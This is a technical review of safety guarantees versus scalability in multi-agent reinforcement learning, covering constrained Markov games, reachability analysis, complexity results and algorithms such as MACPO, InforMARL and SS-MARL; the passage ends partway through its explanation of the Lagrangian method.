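# Efficiency versus safety in scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning

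## Safety guarantees and scale in multi-agent learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as drones, warehouse robots or simulated cars, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Some methods now run with thousands of agents. Proofs that the agents will never collide, or never cause some other outcome their designers forbid, have often covered only a handful of agents, and they tend to require more computation with each agent added. The tension between efficiency and safety in this field largely concerns this difference in scale.

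A small example shows most of the difficulties. Four drones hover at the corners of a square, and each has to fly to the opposite corner. Their straight routes cross at the centre, so drones that set off together at the same speed will meet there. Each route is safe if the other three drones stay at their corners.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings at each time step, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy, written $\pi$. The rewards of one attempt at the task (an episode) add up to the return. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

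$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r$ the reward. For the swap, a designer might give the team −1 for every second until all four drones have arrived. Faster flights then score better, but the score includes no penalty for collisions.

In multi-agent learning, the environment responds to the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at one step. If each drone can move in four directions or hover, four drones have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions and twenty have about 95 trillion. Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that one central controller for the whole group scales badly because of this exponential growth. Such a controller also needs fast and perfect communication in flight. Each agent can instead learn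 alone, which is simple but loses whatever the agents could have learned from shared information.

Most methods fall in between. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use information about all the agents, but after training each agent acts on its own observations. These methods commonly use a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return from the full state and, in some designs, from every agent's actions. The critic guides the training of each drone's policy and is not used in flight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for cooperative problems, though Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined it. Information about the other drones that was available during training may be missing in flight, so a safety argument that relies on the full state does not automatically apply to the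 deployed policies.

### The constrained Markov game

The standard model of the safe version of the problem is the constrained Markov game. In the form that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, gave it, $n$ agents share a reward $R$, and each agent $i$ also has one or more cost functions $C^i_j$, each with its own limit $c^i_j$. The task is to find the joint policy $\pi$ (one policy per agent) that solves

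$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

subject to

$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every cost } j.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action and $a^i_t$ is agent $i$'s part of it. A joint policy is feasible if it meets all the limits. In the drone swap, the state contains every drone's position and velocity, and $C^i$ can be 1 at each step in which drone $i$ is too close to another drone and 0 otherwise. Because the costs are separate from the reward, a faster flight cannot make up for collisions beyond the limit.

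Each cost in this formula depends on the agent's own action, but agents still have to take each other into account because the next state depends on all their actions. Gu and colleagues describe two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction without knowing about the other. Each decision is locally safe, but together they cause a crash.

Other versions of the model, such as the one in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), give each agent its own reward and let its costs depend directly on the joint action. These versions suit competitors, such as cars from different owners. The natural solution is then an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while staying within its cost limits. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and Ramponi (2023)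 consider constrained Markov games a natural description of safe multi-agent learning but generally intractable, and their guarantees apply to a narrower class of games.

### Four strengths of safety claim

Researchers use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim relies on a penalty in the reward. The designer subtracts $\lambda$ points for each collision, and the learning algorithm balances collisions against speed. Suppose that crossing through the centre takes 10 seconds and ends in a collision in 5% of episodes, while flying round the edge takes 14 seconds and never does. With a reward of −1 per second, crossing has an expected return of −10 − 0.05$\lambda$ and the detour has −14, so the detour is better only if $\lambda$ exceeds 80. With a penalty of 50, even a perfect learner crosses through the centre and collides in 5% of episodes.

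The designer would need to know the 5% beforehand to set the penalty well. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the policy respects the constraint. In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe, but they report that large penalties make the reward more variable and so tend to disrupt training. In the collision-avoidance studies they review, policies trained with penalties kept every agent safe in small groups, but violations rose above 3% with 8 agents in one study and with 20 in another.

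An expected-cost constraint, the kind in the constrained Markov game, is a stronger claim because it sets an explicit limit. It is also convenient. The expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected return, so familiar tools carry over, among them the Lagrangian method (which raises the penalty while costs exceed the limit) and trust-region updates (which keep each change of policy small). But the limit applies to an average. Let the cost be 1 for every time step in which any two drones are closer than the safe distance, leave out discounting, and set the limit at 1. Now take a policy with this record per 100 episodes:

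| Episodes | What happens | Cost per episode | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | All drones keep their distance | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Two drones collide and stay tangled for 20 steps | 20 | 100 |

The average is 100/100 = 1, so the policy meets the limit exactly even though it crashes in 5% of episodes. A second policy, whose drones never touch but pass slightly too close for one step in every episode, has the same average cost and satisfies the constraint equally well. Discounting makes the total an even less reliable measure of safety because later unsafe steps count less. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, an unsafe step 200 steps into the flight adds only about 0.13 to the total.

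A stricter variant requires every episode to stay within the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list it in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a cumulative constraint that holds almost surely (with probability one). It would rule out the 20-step tangles, but a one-step collision would still fit a budget of 1.

Next in strength comes a bound on the probability of failure:

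$$\Pr_\pi\big[\, s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \,\big] \le \delta$$

Here $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of forbidden states and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk per episode. At $\delta$ = 0.01, the policy that crashes in 5% of episodes fails. The policy with the near misses breaches the safe distance in every episode, so it also fails unless the designer counts only contact as unsafe.

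Bounds of this sort are hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers often replace them with an expected cost, using the inequality

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\, s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \,\big] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big].$$

If a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, it fails in at most 1% of episodes. A limit of 1, as in the table, is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The inequality can also be very loose. For example, the policy in the table averages one unsafe step per episode but fails with probability 0.05, a twentyfold difference. The two sides are equal when the first unsafe step ends the episode, since the count is then either 0 or 1.

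A probability bound on each time step or each pair of agents gives a weaker guarantee for the whole group over a full episode. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its middle level of safety by a probability that holds at each time step. A drone group that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently from step to step, gets through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. Similarly, if each pair of drones collides with probability at most 0.001 per episode, summing over the six pairs among four drones bounds the group's risk at 0.6%. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, so the sum exceeds 1 and gives no useful bound.

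The strongest claim is all-time safety, under which the group never enters a forbidden state. Garg and colleagues define it through a safe set $S$: a group that starts in $S$ stays in $S$ at all later times. For collisions among drones at positions $p_i$ with a safe distance $r_s$, the set is

$$S = \{\, \|p_i - p_j\| > r_s \text{ for all } i \ne j \,\}.$$

A group of agents can be in $S$ and still be unable to stay there. For example, two drones that rush towards each other from just outside the safe distance are still in $S$ but can no longer brake in time. Proofs therefore use a smaller set of states from which a safe action always remains available. Two ways to keep the group in this smaller set are shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, and barrier functions, which limit how fast the group may approach the edge of the safe region.

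Brunke and colleagues put both penalties and expected-cost constraints in their lowest safety level, where a method only encourages safety. That is fair for robots that must not crash even once, but the distinction matters here because one can prove that a policy meets an expected-cost limit, while a penalty sets no limit. An expected-cost constraint can also be stricter than the lowest level implies. Because costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that violations have probability zero. However, learning algorithms work from samples and approximations, so setting the limit to zero does not show that a trained network achieves it.

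### During training and after it

A safety claim of any strength may cover only the finished policy or the learning process as well. Penalties and expected-cost methods usually aim at the finished policy, so the agents may crash many times during training. Crashes do little harm in a simulator, but with real drones every early mistake can break hardware. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, keeping the intermediate policies safe is much harder and typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe initial policy or well-behaved dynamics. Learning from recorded data avoids this problem because no drone flies during training, but the finished policy still has to be shown safe in flight. A shield built before training can protect the drones both during training and afterward.

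Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm, MACPO, is "safe at every iteration" in the sense that every policy it produces stays within its expected-cost limits. Such a policy can still crash in individual episodes, like the one in the table. The proof also doesn't cover the working version, which estimates quantities that the proof takes as exact. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on dividing a joint safety requirement among agents, notes that practical updates of this type are not guaranteed to be safe on every trajectory, because of sampling error and local approximations.

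### What efficiency covers

Three costs go under the name of efficiency, and a method can be cheap in one and expensive in another.

Computation time includes the time to train a policy or construct a shield, as well as the time to choose each action in flight. A drone that issues fifty commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each, including any safety check. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MACPO as requiring a lot of computation, and the simpler MAPPO-Lagrangian, also from Gu and colleagues, as needing less time on most of the challenging tasks.

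An algorithm that needs little computation per step may still require millions of practice flights to train. Theorists measure this requirement by sample complexity, the number of interactions that suffices to learn a policy of a given quality. Alatur and colleagues derived bounds on sample complexity for their class of constrained games.

Safety constraints can also reduce task performance. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold almost surely usually lower the reward, as when drones keep wide margins and fly long detours. In a group, caution can also lead to deadlock, where agents block one another and stop. Four drones that all give way at the centre of the square may hover there until their batteries run low, always keeping the required distance but never arriving. Control theorists therefore pair safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually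 happens. Deadlock also becomes more common as the group grows. In one of the penalty-based studies that Garg and colleagues review, every agent reached its goal in groups of fewer than three, but deadlocks rose to 1.6% with ten agents.

### What it means to scale

Scaling can mean training with more agents. All three burdens then apply to the larger group, and the algorithm must handle more joint actions and interactions from the start.

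Scaling can also mean training with few agents and adding more only at test time, which researchers call zero-shot transfer when the policy receives no further training. This takes much less computation than training with many agents, and the largest agent counts often come from it. Garg and colleagues describe learned barrier functions trained with a few tens of agents and tested with thousands, but warn that these functions are hard to verify and so give no formal guarantee for the group.

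Higher density is a different kind of growth, with the same drones in less space. A test with a thousand drones need not be more crowded than a test with ten. If each drone has 100 square metres, ten drones need a square about 32 metres wide and a thousand need one about 316 metres wide, and on average a drone has about as many others within sensing range in both. A policy that looks only at nearby drones may then find the larger test hardly harder than the smaller one. Putting the thousand drones into the 32-metre square would leave each with one square metre. A headline number of agents therefore means little without the size of the space. (In work that replaces the individual agents by a distribution, "density" has another meaning, namely how that distribution spreads over the space.)

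### Why the kind of evidence comes first

This section examines how large a group of agents can grow while a safety claim of a given strength still holds, how much computation and how many samples this requires, and how much task performance is lost. Several kinds of evidence are relevant. Complexity results establish how hard the problem is in the worst case for any algorithm. Convergence proofs show that a learning procedure converges under ideal conditions. Computed shields and barrier certificates can guarantee safety at every moment of operation, provided that the model of the agents' movement is correct. Simulations and robot trials measure how often failures occur.

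A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof under stated assumptions, so even a very low failure rate does not qualify. After a thousand simulated swaps without a collision, the true failure probability could still be as high as about 0.3% per swap, at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to starting positions and disturbances like those in the test. A proof's assumptions, however, can fail on real hardware. Garg and colleagues rated the main families of methods in 2023. They credited shields with guarantees in theory and in practice, learned barrier functions and constrained multi-agent learning with guarantees in theory only, and penalty methods with neither.

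A simulation in which a thousand drones rarely collide answers a different question from a proof that four drones never will. Ranking the two by number of drones would put the weaker claim first, so it helps to sort the work by kind of evidence before comparing group sizes.

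## Why guarantees for a whole group grow costly, and what scalable algorithms leave out

A proof that a group of agents is safe has to cover every possible combination of the agents' positions and actions. Each added agent multiplies the number of combinations, which accounts for most of the computation needed to guarantee the whole group's safety.

### Joint actions and joint states

With five actions per drone, as before, $N$ drones have $5^N$ joint actions. Three drones have 125, ten have 9,765,625 and a hundred have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A controller that compares joint actions one by one, several times a second, becomes too slow at around ten drones.

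States multiply even faster, because an agent usually has many more possible states than actions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for working out which states are safe, shows the effect clearly. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between two players. One player steers the system away from a collision, while the other, who may stand for a hostile pilot or the worst possible wind, steers towards it. The computation starts from the collision states and works backwards in time to find every state from which the second player can force a crash. Let $g(x)$ be a function of the state $x$ that is zero or negative exactly where the agents collide, and let $f(x,a,b)$ describe how the state moves when the players choose $a$ and $b$. The method then solves

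$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{b}\; \nabla G \cdot f(x,a,b) = 0, \qquad G(0,x) = g(x)$$

for times $t$ before 0. Wherever $G(t,x)$ is positive, the first player can avoid a collision at time 0 whatever the second player does, and the solution also gives the action that avoids it. A similar equation covers collisions at any moment up to time 0. The method works for almost any law of motion and allows for disturbances, so its guarantees are strong.

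Computers usually solve this equation on a grid. For a robot that moves on a plane, with two state variables for position and two for velocity, a grid with 50 points per variable has 50⁴ = 6.25 million cells, which take up 25 megabytes at four bytes per cell. Two such robots have eight state variables, so the grid needs about 3.9 × 10¹³ cells, or roughly 156 terabytes. A third robot raises the number of cells to about 2.4 × 10²⁰. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions, fewer than two of these robots need. Shields computed from discrete models have the same problem, because the number of states multiplies with each added agent.

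Splitting a system into parts can greatly reduce the size of the grid. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) gives the example of a quadcopter with ten state variables that splits into two parts with four variables and one with two. At 50 points per variable, the grid shrinks from about 10¹⁷ cells to 12.5 million. The guarantee remains exact only if the parts do not influence one another, or do so in a restricted way. Drones in open air move independently, so their laws of motion can be split by drone. However, a collision depends on the positions of two drones at once, so the forbidden states can be split only into pairs of drones.

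### When agents see different things

Separate observations add to the difficulty created by the size of the joint space. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, even for two agents acting on separate observations, it is hard to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. Their result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states.

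| Who observes what | Complexity | Time for an exact solution in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One controller sees the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One controller sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known algorithms |
| Two or more agents each see part of the state | NEXP-complete | Most likely doubly exponential |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The input here is a table of the task that lists every joint action, so even the polynomial time in the first row grows exponentially with the number of agents.

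The doubly exponential time might come from the number of possible policies. An agent that sees only part of the state has to choose its action based on the whole history of its observations. If a drone receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are 62 histories of up to five steps. With five actions, this gives 5⁶², or about 2 × 10⁴³, policies for a single drone. For histories of up to ten steps, there are about 10¹⁴³⁰ policies.

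The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an $n \times n$ board can be filled with tiles from a given set of types, following rules about which types may lie next to one another. The environment draws two board positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own position without knowing the other position. They receive −1 if their tiles break a rule and 0 otherwise, so they can be certain of a 0 only if their policies encode a legal tiling of the entire board. When $n$ = 1,024, drawing the positions takes 40 steps, but the board has more than a million positions to fill.

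The −1 reward in this task represents a collision, and an expected reward of 0 means that the agents never break a rule. The same construction therefore shows that a pure safety question is also NEXP-hard, namely whether two agents with separate observations have any policy that never fails.

No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, because P and NEXP are provably different. Bernstein and colleagues point out that for tasks without a fixed end, the problem is undecidable under several definitions of an optimal policy, so no algorithm can solve all cases, however long it runs.

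The theorem implies much less about any particular fleet, because it concerns exact answers in the worst case, and the tiling task is far more contrived than drones that can see their neighbours. Problems with more structure can be easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) sorts decentralised problems into classes and analyses the complexity of each. A designer can also avoid the general problem by choosing a simple rule and proving it safe. If the four drones in the swap fly at four well-separated altitudes, the proof takes one line, but climbing takes time and energy, and a large fleet would need more altitudes than are available. Guarantees are harder to obtain for a thousand agents than for ten because the joint space is larger. The theorem doesn't explain this increase, since the hardness it describes already appears with two agents.

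### Collisions happen in pairs

A group is free of collisions exactly when every pair in it is, and $N$ agents form only $N(N-1)/2$ pairs.

| Agents | Joint actions (5 each) | Grid cells (50 points, 4 variables each) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9 × 10⁶⁷ | 45 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4 × 10⁶⁷⁹ | 4,950 |
| 1,024 | 6 × 10⁷¹⁵ | about 10⁶⁹⁵⁹ | 523,776 |

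A computer that performs a hundred million distance checks per second can check all 523,776 pairs among 1,024 agents in about five milliseconds. If each agent has ten others within sensing range, only 5,120 pairs need to be checked.

Analysing a pair also takes much less computation than its number of state variables suggests. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) simulates vehicles that fly at constant speed and choose only how sharply to turn. Each vehicle has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. A pair has six, but only the relative position and relative heading matter for a collision, so three are enough. At 50 points per variable, the grid has 125,000 cells instead of 15.6 billion, and identical vehicles can all use the same solution.

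The difficulty returns when one vehicle belongs to several dangerous pairs at once, because the turn that avoids one neighbour may lead into another. The solution for pairs guarantees only that a vehicle can avoid one other vehicle. But only one vehicle in each pair needs to do the avoiding, so Chen and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem at each moment to choose who avoids whom. They proved that this keeps three vehicles safe. In the tightest case, vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1.

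This argument stops at three vehicles, apparently because larger groups have more pairs than avoidances. Three vehicles form three pairs and can carry out three avoidances. Four vehicles form six pairs but can carry out only four avoidances, so if all four converge on the centre of the square, at least two pairs have no guarantee. The method still runs with larger groups, and in simulations it did better than purely pairwise avoidance, but the proof does not extend to them.

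One way to extend a safety guarantee from a few vehicles to many is to limit how many can interact. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) proposes dividing vehicles into teams, so that any method that keeps $K$ vehicles safe can be used to build a guarantee for $N$ vehicles, where $N$ may be much larger than $K$.

Physics gives another reason to expect that local methods can work. Two agents that approach each other head-on at speed $v$ and brake at rate $a$ each need a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. To remain at least $r_s$ apart, they have to notice each other at a distance of

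$$\rho \ge r_s + \frac{v^2}{a}$$

plus whatever they cover while reacting. At 5 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a safe distance of 1 metre, this comes to 6 metres. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. An agent in a fleet of a thousand needs to see no further than one in a fleet of ten, though in a denser crowd it has to satisfy more neighbours at once. The room for cheaper guarantees lies between the exponential growth of the joint space and the roughly constant size of a neighbourhood.

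### Shared parameters

Learning algorithms for large groups also use locality and several other simplifications. Researchers adopted these simplifications to raise the reward quickly, but each removes some quantity that a safety proof would need.

One way to scale is to give every agent the same network, with one set of parameters $\theta$. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (Nayak, Choi and colleagues, 2022) does this in InforMARL, a navigation algorithm in which each agent has to reach a goal without hitting other agents or obstacles. Adding agents then gives the network more experience at every step without increasing the memory needed for policies, and a new agent can join with a copy of the network.

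Proofs like the one Gu and colleagues gave for MACPO proceed agent by agent. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) describes the step these proofs rely on, in which one agent changes its policy by a limited amount, subject to its own cost limits, and accounts for the changes that earlier agents in the sequence have made. If the agents share one network, a single update changes all their policies at once, so the algorithm never computes how changing one agent's policy while holding the others fixed affects the expected costs.

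Identical agents also have no order of priority. In the three-vehicle proof, a fixed table determines which vehicle should avoid which. Agents with the same network can break ties this way only if their observations include something that distinguishes them, such as an identifying number or an absolute position.

### Value factorisation

Another family of algorithms learns the joint action value $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the expected return after the group takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. To avoid comparing all joint actions, these algorithms build $Q$ from one value per agent. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) describe two of them, VDN and QMIX, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. VDN adds up the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a network that ensures a higher individual value never lowers the total. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and together these choices form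 the best joint action under the learned $Q$. For ten drones with five actions each, this requires comparing 50 values instead of 9,765,625.

The restriction causes trouble where actions are harmless alone and dangerous together. Suppose two drones wait on either side of a narrow gap, with these returns:

| | Drone 2 goes | Drone 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1 goes** | −10 | 1 |
| **Drone 1 waits** | 1 | 0 |

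A sum of individual values cannot reproduce this table, because the two diagonals would have to add up to the same number, and they add up to −10 and 2. QMIX can't reproduce it either. If drone 2 waits, drone 1 does better by going, so "go" must have the higher individual value for drone 1. Under QMIX's restriction, "go" must then be at least as good as "wait" when drone 2 goes too, but in the table going gives −10 and waiting gives 1. At least one learned value must therefore be wrong, and it could be the value for both drones going, which matters most for a safety proof.

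Later algorithms loosen the restriction. Zhou and colleagues say that QTRAN covers a wider range of tasks but needs more computation, and that its approximate version does poorly in complex domains. They say that QPLEX scales better. But even an accurate $Q$ for the reward does not measure the costs. CMIX extends QMIX to tasks with cost constraints, including limits on peak cost, but according to Du and colleagues it has no convergence proof.

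### Graph networks over local observations

A network that reads a list of all the other agents' positions needs more inputs for every agent added, so it cannot run with a group of a different size. When Nayak and colleagues instead gave a standard algorithm only the nearby objects and filled empty places in the list with zeros, it learned much worse than with the full list, even with just three agents and three obstacles. They attribute this to objects disappearing from the list when they leave the sensing range and reappearing later.

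InforMARL instead uses a graph in which every agent, obstacle and goal is a node, and a link connects each agent to every object within a sensing radius $\rho$. A graph neural network weights the information arriving over these links and combines it into a vector of fixed length, however many neighbours there are. The network does this twice, so an agent's action depends on its neighbours and their neighbours (its 2-hop neighbourhood). The size of the network does not depend on the size of the group, which makes zero-shot transfer to groups of other sizes possible.

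Each agent decides without the full state, which theorists usually assume is available when they prove convergence. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods in which agents also train without central information, reports that all existing convergence proofs in that field assume agents have the state rather than only a local observation. It calls the combination of decentralized training and local observation "notoriously difficult".

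InforMARL does use information from the whole group during training, but in condensed form. Its critic receives the average of the agents' vectors,

$$X_{\text{agg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x^{(i)}_{\text{agg}},$$

which keeps the critic small. Whether the group is safe depends on the closest pair, and an average doesn't determine a minimum. In a group of 100, one agent on the verge of a collision contributes a hundredth of the critic's input. Critics that keep every agent's information separate have their own problem. Zhou and colleagues note that in MADDPG, an early algorithm of this type, the estimation error grows with the number of agents, whereas a proof for a trained policy would need a bound on that error.

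Nayak and colleagues also varied the sensing radius. Agents earned less reward with a radius of 0.2 metres, the distance they can cover in one time step, than with larger radii, but increasing it beyond 0.5 metres added little. The experiment shows how far an agent must see to earn a high reward, but a safety proof would have to derive the radius from speed and braking distance, as in the formula for two approaching agents. The mean-field approximation goes further than graph networks by replacing individual agents with a distribution, so the model no longer represents pairs of agents.

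### Penalties in place of constraints

In InforMARL's main task, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$r^{(i)}_t = -(\text{distance to goal}) \;-\; 5\,[\text{collision}] \;+\; 5\,[\text{at goal}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The group's reward is the sum over all agents. This is convenient because any standard algorithm can maximise it. The designers need no separate critic for costs and no procedure for enforcing limits.

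An agent earns 5 points for each step at its goal and loses 5 for each step in a collision. If it can reach the goal two steps sooner by brushing against an obstacle for one step, it gains 10 points and loses 5, leaving aside discounting and the further gain from the shorter distance along the way. A collision between two agents loses the group 10 points, so a shortcut that saves three steps still raises the group's total. Even a perfect learner would then accept some collisions, as in the drone swap.

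A safety proof needs the expected cost $J^i_j(\pi)$ from the constrained Markov game, which an algorithm trained on the combined reward never estimates. Its critic predicts a single number in which collisions, distances and arrivals offset one another, so two policies with the same predicted return can have very different collision rates. Du and colleagues criticise InforMARL on this point and add a cost critic to their own algorithm, SS-MARL. The cost critic shares most of its graph network with the policy and the reward critic, so it adds fairly little computation.

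Nayak and colleagues noted that collisions per agent rose as their test groups grew, and they suggested a stricter penalty or, for a formal guarantee, control barrier functions. A stricter penalty would make each collision count more against the reward, but the algorithm would still have no separate estimate of cost.

### Massively parallel short rollouts

Modern simulators run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor or similar chip. The training program advances each copy a few steps to collect a short stretch of experience, called a rollout, then pools the rollouts and updates the policy. Running the copies in parallel saves a lot of time, which matters even more for simulations with many agents.

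Limits on expected cost, however, usually apply to whole episodes. Lim and Yoo (2026) examined the mismatch between these limits and frequent policy updates for a single agent in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the program updates the policy every 10. Most updates then take place without a finished episode to supply the total cost. When an episode does finish, its total comes from 100 successive policies, and the current policy produced only the last 10 steps. If all copies of the environment start together, each batch also covers only one short part of the episode. A batch from the opening steps may contain no collisions only because the agent has not yet reached the crowded area.

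Their remedy staggers the starting times. With an episode of $H$ steps and rollouts of $K$ steps, they divide the copies into $M = H/K$ groups (100 in the example), each at a different point of the episode. Every batch then covers all the slices. If $\bar c_m$ is the average cost that the copies in group $m$ collect during their $K$ steps, the sum

$$\hat J_c = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \bar c_m$$

estimates the undiscounted cost of a whole episode from actions of the current policy only. An error remains, because older policies determined the states from which the rollouts start. Lim and Yoo therefore tighten the limit. Instead of $\hat J_c \le c$, they require

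$$\hat J_c + \beta + \varepsilon \le c,$$

where $\beta$ covers sampling error and $\varepsilon$ the effect of the older policies. They prove that the true expected cost then meets the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is large enough. In practice a learned model supplies $\varepsilon$, so the theorem does not fully cover the working algorithm.

They tested the method on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The results for a simple point robot, trained with constrained policy optimisation (a single-agent method that keeps each update small and within the cost limit), were as follows:

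| Copies | Cost estimate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Last finished episode | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| 2,000 | Staggered | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| 2,000 | Staggered and tightened | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | Staggered | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| 8,000 | Staggered and tightened | 18.8 | 21.2 |

With the naive estimate, the cost was more than twice the limit. Staggering removed most of the excess, and tightening brought the cost below the limit but halved the reward at 2,000 copies. At 8,000 copies, tightening reduced the reward much less, since the main part of $\beta$ shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. A second version that used a critic's predictions instead of sampled costs exceeded the limit in some settings even after tightening.

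A multi-agent version would need a margin for every agent's limit. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 would let 100 limits hold together with the same confidence that one had before (say, 95%), and would make the main part of $\beta$ about one and a half times as large, other things being equal. That increase seems manageable, but Lim and Yoo warn that tightening several constraints at once may make learning too cautious and so restrict it. The result would still limit only average cost.

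### Did anyone ask for guarantees?

Perhaps guarantees are missing simply because the popular benchmarks never required them, and researchers improve what their tests measure. The success rate that Nayak and colleagues report is the share of episodes in which all agents reach their goals. They list collisions separately, so an algorithm can score 100% even if its agents collide. Their reward follows the multi-agent particle environment (MPE), a widely used set of small simulated tasks. Du and colleagues had to modify the same environment, creating Safe MPE, before they could study constraints in it.

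Other work suggests the same. Lim and Yoo note that the tasks available for massively parallel safe learning had short episodes, which is partly why nobody had studied the mismatch with whole-episode limits. The abstract of *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, a 2026 survey by Geng, Pateria and colleagues, mentions numbers of agents, task length, control structures and the scale of popular environments, but not safety. One abstract is weak evidence about a whole field, but Kushwaha and colleagues also describe safe multi-agent learning as a young area, less studied than its single-agent counterpart.

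The neglect of safety is partly linked to scale, because someone has to write the cost functions that define unsafe behavior. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, argue that doing this by hand becomes prohibitively complex as systems grow and rules become more varied. They use a language model to turn written rules into predicted costs, and they built a benchmark, LaMaSafe, to test this. Their agents violated the rules much less often than those of standard algorithms, but the paper states that the method gives no formal guarantee.

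This outcome suggests that neglect is not the whole explanation. An algorithm can do well on a benchmark with costs by keeping its measured cost low, which doesn't require a proof. The history of control theory is stronger evidence that something besides neglect is involved. Researchers in reachability analysis set out to obtain guarantees without a benchmark to prompt them, yet the direct method became intractable beyond two vehicles, and Chen and colleagues needed a special construction to reach three.

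Neglect of safety explains fairly well why scalable algorithms use penalties and lack cost critics, since SS-MARL shows that an algorithm can estimate cost separately and still transfer to larger groups. Better benchmarks could make such estimates routine, but they would not shrink the joint state space. A proof that a large group is safe at all times would still have to work through pairs, teams or neighbourhoods.

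## Convergence proofs for limits on expected cost

It is easier to prove that a group meets a limit on expected cost than that it is safe at all times. A joint policy has only one expected cost for each limit, no matter how many states the group can enter. Theorists only have to prove that a learning algorithm brings this cost below the limit or keeps it there. They have done so for several algorithms, but under assumptions that get harder to meet as the group grows.

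### The Lagrangian method

In the drone swap, a designer with a fixed penalty had to know in advance that it should exceed 80 points per collision. The Lagrangian method finds the penalty during training. For one cost with limit $c$, it replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - c\big),$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large $\lambda$ can push the expression as low as one likes, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy meets the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ leaves just $J(\pi)$.

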